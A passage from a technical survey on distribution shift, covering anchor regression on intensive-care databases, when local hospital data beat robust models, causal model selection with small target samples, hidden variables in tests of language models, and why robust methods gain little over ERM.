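|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | Boosted trees | About 1% lower squared error on four databases, about 3% on PICdb |
| Creatinine | Linear | About 1–3% lower squared error on SICdb (Salzburg), Zigong and PICdb |
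| Kidney injury | Boosted trees | About 1% better on some databases, about 4% on PICdb |

(For kidney injury, the measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which suits rare events.)

Results for lactate and circulatory failure were similar, with gains on some databases, often the three unusual ones. These gains were possible with a good γ, but choosing one in advance was difficult. Choosing γ by leaving out each core database in turn usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which was too small for the unusual databases. For linear models, the best γ also fell about tenfold when the ordinary penalty on the coefficients rose tenfold, so γ can't be set from an estimate of the shift's strength alone.

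Errors differed far more between databases than between methods. The highest error did not necessarily indicate the strongest shift, because outcomes are harder to predict in some places. Londschien and colleagues therefore measured how many local patients a model trained only on the target database would need to match the external model. For creatinine in PICdb, fewer than 100 patients were enough, which marks PICdb as the most dissimilar database.

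On this scale, some gains of around 1% look much larger. When γ was set to its best value, a local model needed about twice as many patients to match anchor boosting on the older Boston database, or linear anchor regression on eICU (the 207 US hospitals), SICdb and Zigong. But once a local model is already good, doubling the number of patients may reduce its error only slightly. The scale is useful to a hospital deciding whether to collect data, because it shows how much patient data would achieve the same gain, but the forecasts are still only around 1% better.

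Using diagnosis codes assigned at the end of a stay as the anchor improved predictions on some databases, which is better than the theory predicts. These codes are not valid anchors, because the patient's condition influences them.

### When local data beat a robust model

A few labelled patients from the target hospital can reduce risk more than a better uncertainty set. In the hospital example, patients at a hospital with shift a have average damage 2x − a. A local model that fits both a slope and an intercept can learn this line, which has a risk of 1, whereas the causal slope has a risk of 2. With Gaussian data, the local model's expected risk is 1.8 with five patients and 1.26 with ten. With 100 inputs and the same noise level, the model would need about 200 patients to bring its expected risk below 2.

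Londschien and colleagues also tested a compromise that refits the external model with local data. For linear models, they minimised the local error plus a penalty on the distance from the external coefficients. For trees, they kept the splits and moved the values in the leaves part of the way towards the best local values. As the number of local patients grew, they found three regimes:

1. With very few local patients, the external model alone is best.
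2. With more, refitting the external model is best.
3. With many, a model trained only on local data is best, and the external data no longer help.

For the core databases other than SICdb, the external data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they stopped helping once about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. For PICdb, they were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients for predicting lactate or creatinine. These ranges are wide, so a hospital should plot its own learning curve. A large external dataset is least useful where patients differ most from those in it. Anchor regression also brought the largest percentage gains there.

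Local data can also help to choose between causal models. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) considers a modeller who has several sets of inputs that may be invariant but does not know which set predicts best at the target. The modeller trains a linear model on plentiful source data for each set, then uses a small labelled sample from the target to help choose or combine the models.

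The target sample has to be large enough to tell the models apart. Let Δ be the gap in target risk between the best model and its closest competitor, k the number of candidate models, and n the number of target cases. The method that Kostin and colleagues propose can use the causal knowledge when Δ is at least of order (log k)/n, provided the source data are plentiful and the inputs do not shift too much. They also prove that no method can do so reliably when Δ is much smaller. Simple cross-validation may need a gap of order 1/√n.

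In the hospital example, the risks of slopes 1 and 2 differ by |a² − 1|, which is 8 at a = 3 and 0.21 at a = 1.1. Under the first rule, detecting the smaller gap takes about 38 times as many local patients. If the required gap shrinks only as 1/√n, it takes about 1,450 times as many. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful under large shifts, where the candidates differ clearly. Under small shifts, the wrong choice is harder to detect but also adds less risk.

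*Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2026) proves a related result without a list of candidates. It assumes, much as IRM does, that some unknown projection of the inputs links the source and the target. Under that assumption, a learner can learn from far fewer target labels. Both results still require some target labels, and both concern a single target, so they guarantee nothing about the next one.

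### Hidden variables in tests of language models

A language model's data also come from different groups, such as topics or kinds of user, so a modeller can apply the same sets and again hold out whole groups. But text may not record every variable that shifts. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, divide shifts into observable and unobservable parts and argue that established methods address only the observable part. The unobserved variables can then bias both training and evaluation.

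For example, suppose a language model answers medical questions with an error rate of 5% when doctors ask and 30% when patients ask. Doctors ask 80% of the test questions, so the measured error rate is 10%. In use, patients ask 80% of the questions, and the error rate is 25%. If nothing in the wording shows who is asking, reweighting the test questions by topic or length will not correct the estimate. Group DRO would not help either if its groups were topics with the same mix of doctors and patients. As with the Puerto Rican income data, the remedy is to record the missing variable or collect test cases from actual use.

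### Explanations for the small gains

Some tests leave little room to improve on ERM. Liu and colleagues examined several tabular datasets that researchers often use to compare demographic groups. They trained a model on the largest group and compared its error on the smallest group with the lowest error that the same kind of model could reach there. The difference was small, so even a perfect robust method could not have done much better. Anchor regression and similar methods have a separate problem when the training environments differ only weakly.

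The strength of the baseline also matters. Tuning alone closed much of the gap between ERM and group DRO on Waterbirds, and tree ensembles often beat DRO applied to other kinds of model. A gain over a badly tuned network is weak evidence that the uncertainty set helps. But a strong baseline does not explain why accuracy still fell by 10 to 20 points in several of the WhyShift pairs, which left room for a better method.

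Namkoong's analysis suggests that the set is often wrong for such data. The worst-case distribution in a ball around the Californian data did not resemble any of the real target states, and even a model trained on California had low accuracy on that distribution. When he and his colleagues trained tree ensembles on the worst-case distribution from a KL ball, the lowest accuracy across 50 target states improved on the insurance task, but overall accuracy dropped a lot. The set can instead be restricted to the variables that shifted most, but in their experiments the results varied greatly with the variables they selected.

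Methods that learn the directions of shift from several environments avoid some of this arbitrariness, but they can fail when the target shifts in other directions, as anchor regression and DRIG did in the gene-suppression experiment. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues give two further reasons why ERM often beats strictly invariant models. The training environments usually do not identify the invariant inputs, and even when they do, those inputs may predict poorly at the target.

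For tabular data, a wrong set seems the best-supported explanation, since DRO often failed even in the worst state and despite large shifts. But in the intensive-care results the anchor penalty did help, mostly by a few per cent. A modeller can distinguish some of these cases by training a model on the test environment's own data. If that model is hardly better than ERM, there was little to gain from robustness. If it is much better than ERM but the robust model is not, the modeller can check whether the inputs moved in a direction that training covered. A larger radius may help if they did. Otherwise, or if the relation between inputs and outcome changed, the modeller needs a different set or data from the new environment.
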